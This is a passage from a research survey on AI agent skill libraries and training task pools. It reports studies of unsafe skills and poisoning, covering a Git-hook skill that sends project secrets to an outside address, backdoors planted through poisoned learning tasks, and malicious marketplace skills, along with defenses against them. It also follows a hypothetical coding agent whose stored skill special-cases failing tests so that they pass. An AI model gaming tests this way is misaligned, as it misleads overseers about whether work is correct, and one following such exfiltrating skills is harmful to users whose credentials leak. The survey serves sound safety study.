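A skill library can raise or lower token use. In one of Chalef and colleagues' benchmarks, the list of 62 skills added about 2,300 tokens to every model call. The tasks were short, and the number of tokens used per successful task rose in seven of nine comparisons. On much longer banking tasks, it fell in all eight comparisons, by 7% to 45%, probably because the skills saved steps.

### Compiling skills from verified runs

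In Zep's service, a run can support a new skill only if it succeeded and something other than the agent confirmed the success, such as a test suite or an authorised person. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one piece of support. One model call proposes the skill, cites the events that support each claim, and replaces particulars such as names and identifiers with placeholders. Ordinary software checks that the cited events exist, and a second model call judges whether they support the claims. If only one task supports the skill, the skill's conditions can cover only that task's tools and environments.

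The service never runs a new skill before admitting it, because that would require a safe copy of each customer's tools. Customers can test it themselves and report the result. After admission, the service ranks a skill by how well its text matches the task, multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{k \cdot \frac{n}{n+1} + s}{k + t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks that support the skill, $t$ is the number of later uses with a verified outcome, $s$ is the number of those uses that succeeded, and $k$ is the number of uses the starting estimate counts as. With one supporting task and an illustrative $k$ of 4, a skill starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.71 after three successful uses. The weight estimates $p_s$, not the gain over $p_0$. Chalef and colleagues say that only a controlled evaluation could estimate a skill's causal effect.

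One set of evaluations covered customer service for a bank, coding against simulated apps, and office work under written policies. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted every task, a service compiled skills from its successes, and three cheaper models attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. Success rose in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. Most of the gain came on tasks that Opus had solved. On the banking tasks, the cheaper models gained 17.0 points on the 40 tasks that Opus passed in all four attempts, and 0.6 points on the 30 that it never passed. These results show that a cheap model can repeat what a strong one worked out, but they are limited evidence of how much the skills help on new tasks.

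A smaller experiment did test new tasks. Qwen3-8B learned 22 skills from its own 204 training runs in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and then worked in rooms it had not seen. When every prompt contained the same solved example, whatever the task, the skills raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the prompt contained a solved example of the right type of task, they raised it only from 74.6% to 82.8%. All the researchers work for the company that sells the service.

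Generalising can also lose a distinction. One scenario in the coding benchmark had a variant about items "liked and downloaded" and another about items "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one of the two rules, and two of the model configurations did worse on that scenario with skills than without.

### Tests before admission

Badhe and colleagues compare 19 systems by how they check a skill before saving it. The checks range from none at all to a language model's opinion, unit tests, and formal proofs. They list Voyager under unit tests, but Wang and colleagues describe it as using a GPT-4 instance to judge the result of a single run. When the system in *Memento-Skills* revises an existing skill, it generates a new test case, runs the revised skill on it, has a model score the answer, and restores the old version if the revised one fails.

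Passing one test is weak evidence that a skill is reliable. A faulty skill that works in 60% of situations has a 60% chance of passing one randomly chosen test but only about an 8% chance of passing five independent ones ($0.6^5 \approx 0.078$). These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. If a model writes both the skill and its test, it may overlook the same situation in both.

### Learning to curate

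Whether a new skill helps becomes clear only on later tasks, so a system can use those tasks to learn which library edits help. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into an executor with frozen weights, which does the tasks, and a curator, which edits the library. After each task, the curator receives the run, the executor's own judgement of whether it succeeded, and some related skills. The curator can then insert, update or delete skills.

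The researchers trained the curator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GRPO. Each round of training starts with an empty library and a group of related tasks, which the executor works through in order. The curator's reward is

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + r^{\text{call}} + 0.1\, r^{\text{quality}} + 0.05\, r^{\text{short}}$$

The first term is the executor's average success on all tasks after the first, which is excluded because the library is still empty. The other terms reward edits that the software can carry out, skills that another model rates as useful, and a library that is short compared with the text the curator read. The last term discourages the curator from copying whole runs into the library.

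The table shows average success on 140 ALFWorld tasks.

| Who edits the library | Qwen3-8B executor | Qwen3-32B executor | Gemini 2.5 Pro executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no library) | 47.9% | 54.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.1% | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 61.2% | 68.6% | 80.2% |

With the smallest executor, the trained curator beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, by more than 10 points. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that Gemini wrote skills that did not suit a weak executor. With Gemini as the executor, the lead shrank to 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs. Training the curator on random sequences instead of related tasks lowered success with the smallest executor from 61.2% to 57.3%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 4.6 points, so this comparison is only suggestive.

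Early in training, the curator mostly inserted skills, often padded with generic tips. Later it updated existing skills more often and added instructions for handling failures and for departing from the usual steps. It rarely deleted skills at any stage.

### Retrieval from a growing library

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) proposes that a model chooses skills reliably up to some library size and then gets sharply worse, mainly because it confuses similar skills. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the model in that study chose correctly 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Accuracy fell 14 points with each doubling after 64, a steadier decline than the hypothesis predicts.

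Other studies found that the decline starts at different library sizes. In *SkillCoach* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash began to choose skills less well when the library held about 26 irrelevant ones, while another model's choices did not worsen until about 194. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Performance dropped between 1 and 10 skills and then changed little. In most of the failures, the agent called no skill at all rather than a wrong one.

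A library of 256 skills would also take up about 25,600 tokens of context at startup, at 100 tokens per description. Much larger libraries need a search step, which also becomes less accurate as the library grows. *SkillZip* (2026) expanded a library from 200 to 100,000 skills while keeping the queries the same. The top result of an existing search method was correct 72.1% of the time with the smallest library and 41.8% with the largest, and the method's rate of returning a similar but wrong skill rose from 8.5% to 48.2%. SkillZip's own method searches sections of skills instead of whole skills, and its accuracy fell much more slowly. Another remedy is to narrow the set of skills before searching. Zep's service, for example, can restrict a search to skills for one type of task.

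### Checking whether stored skills still hold

A skill on the right subject can still be wrong for the task, for example if it assumes a tool that is missing. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian et al., 2026) stores each skill with a checklist of observable behaviour, such as required steps, forbidden actions and preconditions. After a run, the software calculates the weighted share of criteria that were met. The run passes if it scores at least 0.7 and breaks no mandatory criterion.

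The software then compares this verdict with the actual outcome. The checklist may be too loose if the run met it but the task failed, or too strict if the run broke it but the task succeeded. A model proposes a revision, and the software tests it on stored runs. The revised checklist must not disagree with the outcomes more often than the old one, reject more successful runs, or have lower balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs.

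Before each task, the system retrieves candidate skills by similarity. It then filters them using their stored conditions and a second model that judges whether each skill applies. During training, that model rejected 29.6% of the candidates with high confidence.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent while the library changed alongside it. These are the results on ALFWorld:

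| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a library | 77.6% |
| Library that never changes | 73.4% |
| New skills added, none revised | 68.8% |
| Skills retrieved by similarity alone | 71.9% |
| Skills also filtered by stored conditions, but not by the second model | 89.1% |
| Revisions accepted without the test on stored runs | 75.0% |
| Full system | 95.3% |

Four of the five weakened versions did worse than reinforcement learning with no library, so an unmaintained or unfiltered library may be worse than none. But the full system accepted only ten revisions, and it is hard to see how those could account for most of the 26.5-point gap between it and the version that only adds skills. A cleaner test changed only the library of the fully trained agent, which succeeded 78.6% of the time without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one. The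 additions and revisions together therefore raised its success rate by about 6 points.

The final library had about 200 entries. Another method, Skill1, reached 97.5% on the same benchmark with a library of 5,000, though the two methods may count entries differently.

### Revision, changed interfaces and retirement

When an agent fails while using a skill, the instructions may be wrong, or the agent may have ignored them. Tan and colleagues separate these cases by having a model label each instruction as followed, not followed or not covered (its situation never arose), without seeing whether the run passed. In their example, a skill tells the agent to report a total in US dollars. Every order is in euros, so the agent decides it doesn't need to convert, and fails. The instruction was right but easy to skip, so the revision adds that the agent must convert even when all orders share a currency.

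With SkillPlumber, which revises skills up to five times per failed task, GPT-5.5 solved 143 of 207 tasks. It solved 90 with the original skills and 124 with the strongest competing revision method. Each skill was revised and scored on the same task, and revision stopped at the first pass, so some of the 53 extra successes over the original skills may come from having more attempts.

Skills also break when the software around them changes. Chalef and colleagues had to rewrite older worked examples for ALFWorld because the examples used the command "put X in/on Y", while the version they installed accepted only "move X to Y". A stored skill that used the old command would also have failed, even though the skill itself had not changed. The SKILL.md format lets a writer describe the required environment in up to 500 characters of free text, but this helps only if the writer foresaw the dependency.

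A failure like this is easy to notice, and later uses will lower the skill's success rate. *Memento-Skills* rewrites a skill that fails, and creates a new one if the old one's success rate has dropped below a threshold after enough uses. Microsoft's *EvoLib* merges similar skills and gives more weight to those that contribute to later tasks. Zep's service can retire skills that are based on a single task and that agents don't use. If someone deletes a run that a skill cites, the service withdraws the skill immediately and schedules a repair.

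### Chains and combinations

A chain of skills can fail more often than any single skill in it. Suppose an online shop's agent handles each order with five skills: reading the order, computing shipping, adding tax, charging the card and sending a confirmation. If each works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chain works $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. The chain works 95% of the time if all five skills fail on the same orders, and 75% if no two ever fail on the same order. To reach 95% with independent failures, each skill would have to work about 99% of the time.

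Checking the result of each step makes the chain much more reliable. If the agent notices every failure and retries once, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole chain 98.8% of the time. If a check wrongly passes a failed step, the agent doesn't retry and the next skill starts from a bad result.

Two skills that each help alone can also do harm together. For example, one skill might round each item's price to the cent, and another might round the total after adding tax. Each could be correct by itself, but an invoice that goes through both could be off by a cent. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks without skills, 70% with either of two skills, and 55% with both, then both skills would pass if tested separately, but adding the second would lower the success rate by 15 percentage points.

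Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, measure a skill's contribution inside a library $\mathcal{B}$ by removing it and running the same examples again:

$$\Delta_s = V(\mathcal{B}) - V(\mathcal{B} \setminus \{s\})$$

One test measured the contribution of individual skills in MemSkill, an agent whose skills govern what it records from long conversations. The system had admitted a new skill because the average reward rose by 0.006. In the test, the new skill contributed −0.005, while an older skill that records new facts contributed +0.084. The test could measure a single skill's contribution only to within about ±0.04, so the new skill had no detectable effect. The older skill's contribution fell to +0.018 when the researchers first removed another skill that captures relationships, which shows that its value depended on what else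 was in the library.

Before each admission decision, the CASS method removes random small groups of skills, measures the average loss per removed skill, and adds a share of the ordinary reward. CASS accepted one of 12 proposed skills, while the original rule accepted six. The skills that the original rule added lowered scores by 3.5 and 3.1 points on two benchmarks and raised them by 2.5 points on a third. The evidence that skills depend on one another is stronger than the evidence that good skills become harmful when combined with others.

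A skill's usefulness also depends on the type of task. The skill for recording new facts clearly helped on conversations, but on questions that require combining several documents, its measured contribution was −0.035, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

### The shortcut gets a name

The coding agent now turns its shipping-cost run into a skill called "repair-pricing-function", which it describes as a way to fix functions that return a wrong amount. The skill's instructions are to read the expected value from the failing test, try correcting the formula, and, if the test still fails, add a special case that returns the expected value for the tested input.

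Generalising the shortcut has made it more dangerous. The number 14.50 in the run might have made a reviewer suspicious, but the skill uses placeholders instead, so it works on any test that shows its expected value. Zep's compiler requires such placeholders, and its other checks might not stop the skill either, because the test suite confirmed the success and each step cites something the agent did. A reviewing model might still flag the last instruction, but the rules do not require it to.

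The description matches every later complaint about a wrong price, so the agent loads the skill each time and passes, and each pass raises the skill's rank in the search results. The skill scores well even on the utility formula. If the agent passes 40% of pricing tests without the skill and all of them with it, the gain is 60 percentage points, and the cost term is probably negative because the agent spends less time on formulas. Removing the skill and rerunning the tests would confirm the gain.

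The methods for revising skills would not correct this skill either. SkillPlumber revises a skill only after a failure, and this one doesn't fail. In Skill-V, a criterion that forbids fixed prices would reject runs that pass the tests, so the software would treat the criterion as too strict, and the stored runs would support loosening it.

A verifier that also checked parcels the agent had never seen would reverse most of these signals. The skill's success rate would fall to nearly zero, and its measured gain would turn negative. A developer could then delete the folder, but the special cases would remain in every function the agent had patched with the skill.

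## How unsafe procedures persist in skill libraries

Like the pricing skill, which outlived the bug report that led to it, far more harmful procedures can outlast the tasks that produced them. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. A user asks Claude Code to write a Git hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically at set moments, and to save it as the standard convention. The hook should send the project's local environment files, which often contain passwords and keys, to an address that the user says belongs to the team. Claude Code complies, and a learning method turns the run into a skill. In a later session, the user asks only for the standard Git hooks in a fresh copy of a project. The agent loads the skill and writes a hook that sends the new project's secrets to an outside address. Without the skill, it writes a harmless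 hook.

A filter that reads requests would not flag the second request, because the harmful instruction is now in the library. Ending the session doesn't remove the instruction either, because the library is kept between sessions.

### Writing, retrieving and following

Mao and colleagues call this failure skill misevolution and divide it into three steps. The agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill, a later task retrieves the skill, and the agent causes harm by following it. If any step does not happen, the harm does not recur.

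To observe each step, they built a test in which only the skill library passes from one task to the next. Every task starts with a new conversation in a new container, an isolated computing environment that the software discards afterwards. The 525 tasks form 25 episodes of 21. In each episode, the agent does three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones, then repeats this pattern twice. The learning method updates the library after every three tasks. The last three tasks are harmless and run in a new session with the final library, $\mathcal{L}_7$. An episode shows skill misevolution if that library contains an unsafe skill, one of the last three tasks $q$ retrieves it, and

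$$\text{Harm}(q, \mathcal{L}_7) > \text{Harm}(q, \mathcal{L}_0)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the library before any learning, and Harm is 1 if the agent completes a harmful objective and 0 otherwise.

The episodes cover three ways a skill can lose an important distinction. In eight, an unsafe procedure gets a harmless label such as "monitoring", so a later request for ordinary monitoring can trigger it. In another eight, the skill keeps a useful piece of automation but drops a limit on the data it may collect or the access it may have. In the other nine, the skill stores a whole chain of collecting, processing and sending data, and the agent may run all of it on a task that needs only one part.

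The researchers tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw (an assistant that people run on their own computers), all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. They tested each agent with each of five published methods for learning skills, and Hermes also with its built-in method, for 21 combinations in total.

### Harm in the new session

Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations. In the new session, they retrieved one during a task in 19 combinations and did harm in 15 (14 according to a second judge). Agents that learned nothing did almost no harm in that session. Learning raised success on the harmless learning tasks in 15 combinations and on the malicious ones in 17. A developer who ranked the methods by usefulness alone would miss the increased success on malicious tasks.

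How often the agents did harm depended heavily on the learning method. The four agents did harm on 25.3% to 30.7% of the new-session tasks with EvoSkill and on none with SkillOpt. The agent's design also mattered, since the rate with AutoSkill ranged from 14.7% on OpenClaw to 29.3% on Codex.

Mao and colleagues then replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones and ran all 21 combinations again. Average new-session harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the share of new-session tasks that the agent completed changed little (50.1% with malicious tasks and 52.9% without). This is good evidence that most of the harm came from the malicious tasks and not from skill learning itself.

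A few malicious tasks may be enough to make agents cause more harm in later sessions. In two combinations studied more closely, the average rate of harm in new sessions rose from 16.0% before any malicious task to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Mixing harmless runs into the same updates did not weaken the unsafe procedure. The agents also did harm on 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks when the malicious tasks came early, compared with 19.8% when the malicious tasks came late, because more tasks followed the unsafe update.

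Harm rose after the first three malicious tasks in both combinations, but the percentages are too rough to show exactly how much. The 16.0% comes from agents that had not yet learned anything, and such agents did almost no harm in the main comparison. Claude Code with AutoSkill did harm on 34.7% of new-session tasks in this experiment but 16.0% in the main one, although both apparently used the same task schedule.

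### Planted requests and model judges

The researchers wrote the malicious requests, which made up half of the learning tasks, and built the episodes from patterns that had already caused this kind of failure in automated trials. The benchmark therefore tests whether harm can persist through a library but doesn't estimate how often this happens to ordinary users.

The feedback signal also rewarded harmful behaviour. On malicious tasks, SkillsVote and SkillOpt counted completing the harmful objective as success, and EvoSkill treated a refusal as a failure from which to learn. This is realistic if the requester also rates the result, but a company's own verifier might score the same run differently. Even without learning, the four agents completed between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks. An underlying model that refused more of them would probably leave fewer unsafe runs to turn into skills.

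Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each run was harmful, and Kimi K2 rated each skill from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. Three people labelled 450 runs without seeing the models' verdicts. Gemini agreed with the majority on 93.3% of them, about as often as two people agreed with each other (93.8%). But it flagged 12 runs that people considered harmless, or 4.4% of such runs, which is as high as some of the harm rates the researchers report for protected agents. The sample deliberately included borderline runs, so false alarms are probably rarer in the benchmark as a whole.

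Retrieval logs are an incomplete record of which skill caused which harm. On Codex with AutoSkill, 24.0% of new-session tasks retrieved an unsafe skill, but 29.3% ended in harm. In one episode, Codex wrote a harmful hook without any recorded retrieval.

### Unsafe skills from ordinary work

Agents can also learn unsafe skills without malicious requests. In *SkillHarness*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a benchmark of web tasks with site rules, such as a policy for working in a customer database, and reviewed the learned skills by hand. Of the 16 skills from one existing method, which learns from successful runs, 12 broke the rules, as did 17 of the 39 from another. Their own method also records failures and observed rule violations, and attaches conditions to each skill, such as verifying the user's consent before submitting data. Only one of its 46 skills broke a rule. The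 counts are small and the methods did not all learn from the same tasks, but the result is consistent with the explanation that a successful run shows only that the agent finished the task, not that it followed the rules.

Shao and colleagues found a similar problem with tools that agents write for themselves. They gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks, each pair aimed at a different type of software vulnerability. In one pair, the agent first had to extract an archive and could save its code as a tool. It then had to extract another archive, which might contain a file path pointing outside the chosen folder. A tool that doesn't check paths could then overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

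On average, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. In 34.5% of all cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Reviewing the code when the agent saves it would therefore address only about half of the failures. A model judged the outcomes, and the experiment did not measure how often the agents would have made the same mistakes without a saved tool.

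In another hand-built case, an agent wrote a tool that removes a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. The tool was adequate for that job, but the agent later used it on medical records, where it left in age and postal code, which can identify a patient.

The same study tested whether agents accept tools that other people have tampered with. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, creating 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each project into a tool. The best model refused 7.28% of the time and the worst 0.27%. When the prompt told the model to refuse unsafe projects, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69.0%. Because all the samples were malicious, the test could not measure how often the warning would make an agent reject safe projects.

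### Checks at both ends, and their cost

Shao and colleagues proposed scanning new tools when they are added and having a model check them again before reuse, but did not test this. Mao and colleagues built and tested SafeEvolve, a similar system for skills that wraps around an existing learning method.

When the method proposes a skill, a critic model reads it together with its lineage, which here includes earlier versions and the outcomes of later tasks. The critic gives the skill a risk score $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and marks the unsafe passages. A second model then deletes or narrows only those passages and is not allowed to add text. If the result still loads and has a lower risk score, it replaces the original. After two failed attempts, the original enters the library anyway, with its risk score attached.

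When retrieving skills, the system ranks them by estimated usefulness minus risk, $u - \rho$. If a task ends in harm, the system gives a mark to every skill retrieved for it. It removes a skill that has two marks, whose risk reaches 0.6, or whose usefulness falls too low. SafeEvolve-UP, a gentler variant, first replays a few harmless tasks with the repaired skill and rejects the repair if the agent does worse. It then suspends the original skill instead of deleting it.

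The researchers tested these checks only on OpenClaw, with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The table shows averages for the new session, including those for two existing OpenClaw security products and a control that manages the library by usefulness alone.

| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
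| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 11.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 24.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 30.7% | 72.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm the most, to 4.0% of tasks, but lowered usefulness by 12.7 points. SecureClaw's harm rate was 4.7%, a difference of one task out of 150, and its agents completed more tasks than unprotected ones. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that far fewer tasks retrieved an unsafe skill. The control, which was ordinary library upkeep with no information about safety, still removed about three quarters as much harm as SafeEvolve, and its agents were the most useful of all.

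Most of the drop in task completion seems to come from retirement, the rule that removes skills after repeated harm or high risk. Without this rule, the agents completed 60.7% of tasks instead of 40.7%, and harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%. The rule may lower completion partly because the system counts harm against every skill retrieved for a task, including skills that had nothing to do with the harm. The rule also needs a judge that detects harm after each task, which a deployed agent may not have.

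The coding agent's pricing skill would probably survive these checks. The critic looks for dangers such as leaked secrets, unauthorised access and skipped verification, so it might not flag a special case for one parcel. If it did, the second model could delete the special case and keep the advice to correct the formula. SafeEvolve-UP might then undo this repair, because the skill would pass fewer pricing tests in the replay. The harm count would not rise either, because each run that uses the shortcut passes.

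### Poisoned experience

An attacker can get a harmful skill into an agent's library without editing the library, just as they can plant memories without access to the memory store. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) put poisoned tasks among those from which agents learned their skills. An unwanted behaviour then appeared on an average of 79.6% of test tasks that carried a particular marker, ranging from 59.3% to 100% across 12 combinations of learning method and task type. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 points.

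A developer who tested these skills on ordinary tasks would notice almost nothing. Counting harmful uses would not help much, because the behaviour rarely appears until a marked task arrives. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) concludes that scanning the finished skill is not enough, and that a system must also limit which runs can contribute to instructions shared by many tasks or users. In the Git example, the system would not let one user's run set a convention for everyone else.

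### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Agents can also install skills that strangers wrote. These skills skip the learning step but stay in the library, where agents retrieve them for later tasks like any others. In February 2026, the security company Koi audited ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and identified 341 malicious skills among 2,857. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026), 335 belonged to a single campaign that tricked users into installing software that steals passwords and other data. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March count by Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry.

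Surveys that cover more skills and require stronger proof find a much smaller share of malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by observing what they did. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in its collection to a few large campaigns, most of them using methods already common in attacks on other software repositories. The share of malicious skills in a marketplace therefore depends heavily on whether a large campaign is active.

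A skill can be dangerous without being malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, according to the summary in *SkillProbe* (2026).

In response to the February attacks, ClawHub began scanning every skill at publication and rescanning active ones daily (The Decoder, *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*). The scans cannot reliably catch harmful instructions written in plain language. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One fetched its list of financial products from the publisher's website each time the agent used it, so the publisher could change the agent's recommendations without changing the skill. ClawHub deleted all five after the report.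 The security firm AIR also tested the scanners with a harmless fake skill, which passed and reportedly reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

Stricter scanning can also produce more false alarms. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the share of skills flagged as suspicious by marketplaces' own scans ranges from 6% on one marketplace to 46.8% on ClawHub. At the high end, either many of the skills are malicious or many of the warnings are false. *MalSkills* (2026) checked 620 skills that its own detector had flagged and confirmed 400 as malicious, so about a third of the warnings were false alarms. Of the 400 confirmed cases, 262 were in marketplaces that already ran security checks.

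Removing a listing often does not end an attack. ClawHub took down one malicious skill on 3 February 2026, and Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) reports that the attacker returned with a renamed copy the same day. In August, researchers at Zenity Labs described attackers who cloned existing skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. In November, AIR found fake versions of popular coding skills that installed a data-stealing program on Windows. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the original account was gone, but 487 public repositories still carried the malicious files and one of the skills was still on a marketplace, where it had passed three security audits.

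## Task pools built from past failures

Unlike a skill library, a task pool gives an agent only problems to practise on, not procedures to follow. A typical entry has a task description, a starting environment such as a code repository or a simulated shop, and a verifier. It may also include a reference solution that the verifier uses but the agent never sees, and the success rate of recent attempts.

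To build a task pool from past failures, a model reads failed runs and diagnoses what went wrong. It then writes new tasks that exercise the same weakness, or finds old ones that do. The system checks that each task can be solved, and a curriculum selects tasks of suitable difficulty. The agent attempts them, and a training algorithm updates the agent's weights. The updated agent fails at different things, so the system soon has to repeat the diagnosis and selection.

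Zhao and colleagues' agents, which learned only lessons from failed runs, rarely improved on new tasks. With a task pool, a failed run determines only what the agent practises, and the agent learns from its later attempts, some of which succeed.

### Levels, obstacle courses and relabelled goals

Researchers first developed these methods for game-playing agents and simulated robots. Prioritised level replay, which Minqi Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps a buffer of game levels and gives each a score. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, explain how it chooses a level. The chance of drawing level $i$ is

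$$P_i = (1-\tau)\,\frac{r_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_k r_k^{-1/\beta}} + \tau\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}$$

Here $r_i$ is the level's rank by score, and a smaller $\beta$ concentrates the draws on the top ranks. In the second term, $a_i$ is the number of draws since level $i$ last came up, so levels that the agent hasn't played for a while are more likely to be drawn. The constant $\tau$ is the weight of this term. Suppose three levels rank first, second and third, and the sampler last drew them 1, 4 and 15 draws ago. With $\beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, their chances are about 40%, 25% and 35%, so the sampler is more likely to draw the third level than the second.

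Early versions based the score on estimates of how far the agent fell short of the best possible result. Mitsides and colleagues instead use learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), published by Rui Wang and colleagues in 2019, also invents its own levels. It pairs each obstacle course in a two-dimensional simulator with its own two-legged walker, and makes new courses by altering old ones, such as by widening a gap. It keeps a new course only if the current walkers find it neither too easy nor too hard. It also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. Walkers trained directly on the hardest courses usually failed, so the easier courses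 along the way mattered.

Mitsides and colleagues have a language model write the levels as code for Craftax, a survival game. Their system picks a level that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants it solves less than a quarter of the time, then asks the model for a new variant. The trained agents scored 17% higher on average than those trained with the strongest earlier method, and sometimes won late-game fights that earlier agents never won.

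Hindsight experience replay, from Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2017, lets an agent learn from a failed run by changing the run's goal. If a robot arm pushes a puck to the wrong spot, the method stores the run again as a successful attempt to reach that spot.

*CORE* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) turns failed runs by agents that operate websites and phone apps into new training tasks. A model reads a failed run and writes a task that the run did complete. A second step rejects vague tasks, such as adding something to a cart without naming the item. The agent then trains on the run together with its new task, so each entry in the pool includes a solution as well as a task.

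On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, an agent succeeded at 12.07% of tasks after two rounds of training with relabelling and 9.48% without it. The difference is three tasks, and the agent had trained on some of the 116. In another test, a model judged that the new goal fitted the run better than the original in 78.9% of web cases and 82.8% of phone cases. The runs had failed their original goals, so a new goal could easily fit better even if the run didn't fully achieve it.

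### Mixed groups and the right difficulty

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all get the same reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, it needs a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure. If each of $G$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Mixed groups, four attempts | Mixed groups, eight attempts |
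|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| 5% or 95% | 18.5% | 33.7% |
| 20% or 80% | 58.9% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% |

With two attempts, the formula reduces to $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the learnability score. A larger group is more likely to be mixed but uses more compute. At a 5% success rate, 1,000 attempts yield about 46 mixed groups of four or 42 of eight. Choosing tasks with success rates closer to 50% helps far more. At a 50% success rate, 1,000 attempts yield about 219 mixed groups of four.

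*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026) measured how often self-generated tasks produce mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and others fail. A model called the Injector puts bugs into working code repositories, and a second model, the Student, makes four attempts to repair each one. All four attempts failed on 47 of the 63 bugs and succeeded on three. Only the other 13 groups were mixed, so 79.4% of the tasks gave GRPO no signal. The mixed groups came from only a few of the original code issues, although the sampling was even across four programming languages.

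### Diagnosing failures and writing new tasks

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, called the Solver, to serve customers in a simulated online shop. The Solver attempts each task eight times. After every 12 batches, a Controller model looks for recurring errors in a sample of runs that scored below 0.5, such as choosing the wrong variant of a product or failing to cancel an order after finding it. The Controller also receives some successful runs, so that it doesn't target skills the Solver already has. It prioritizes errors that persist from round to round, and lowers the priority of an error once the Solver passes tasks that test for it.

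A Proposer model then writes up to ten new tasks, working backwards from a solution. In the simulated shop, it first carries out a valid series of tool calls, then writes a customer's request that those calls would satisfy. If the Solver has been confusing product variants, the request might involve several similar products that differ in size, colour or material. The executed calls become the reference answer, so each task has at least one solution.

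The new tasks join the original ones in the pool. Before each update, the software discards any group of eight attempts that all passed or all failed. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested the trained model on a shop with the same tools and rules but different customers, orders and products. The table shows how often the model succeeded in a single attempt, in both of two attempts, and in all of three.

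| Training | One attempt | Two out of two | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0% | 55.6% | 47.4% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |

A stronger model, which had already trained on example conversations, started with a success rate of 74.3%. Training it on general tasks lowered that rate to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. The researchers suggest that the general tasks led the model to repeat tool calls pointlessly or exploit flaws in the reward. The errors changed during training, from missing steps early on to subtler lapses, such as not asking the customer for a confirmation that the shop's rules require. The experiments covered only one kind of shop work.

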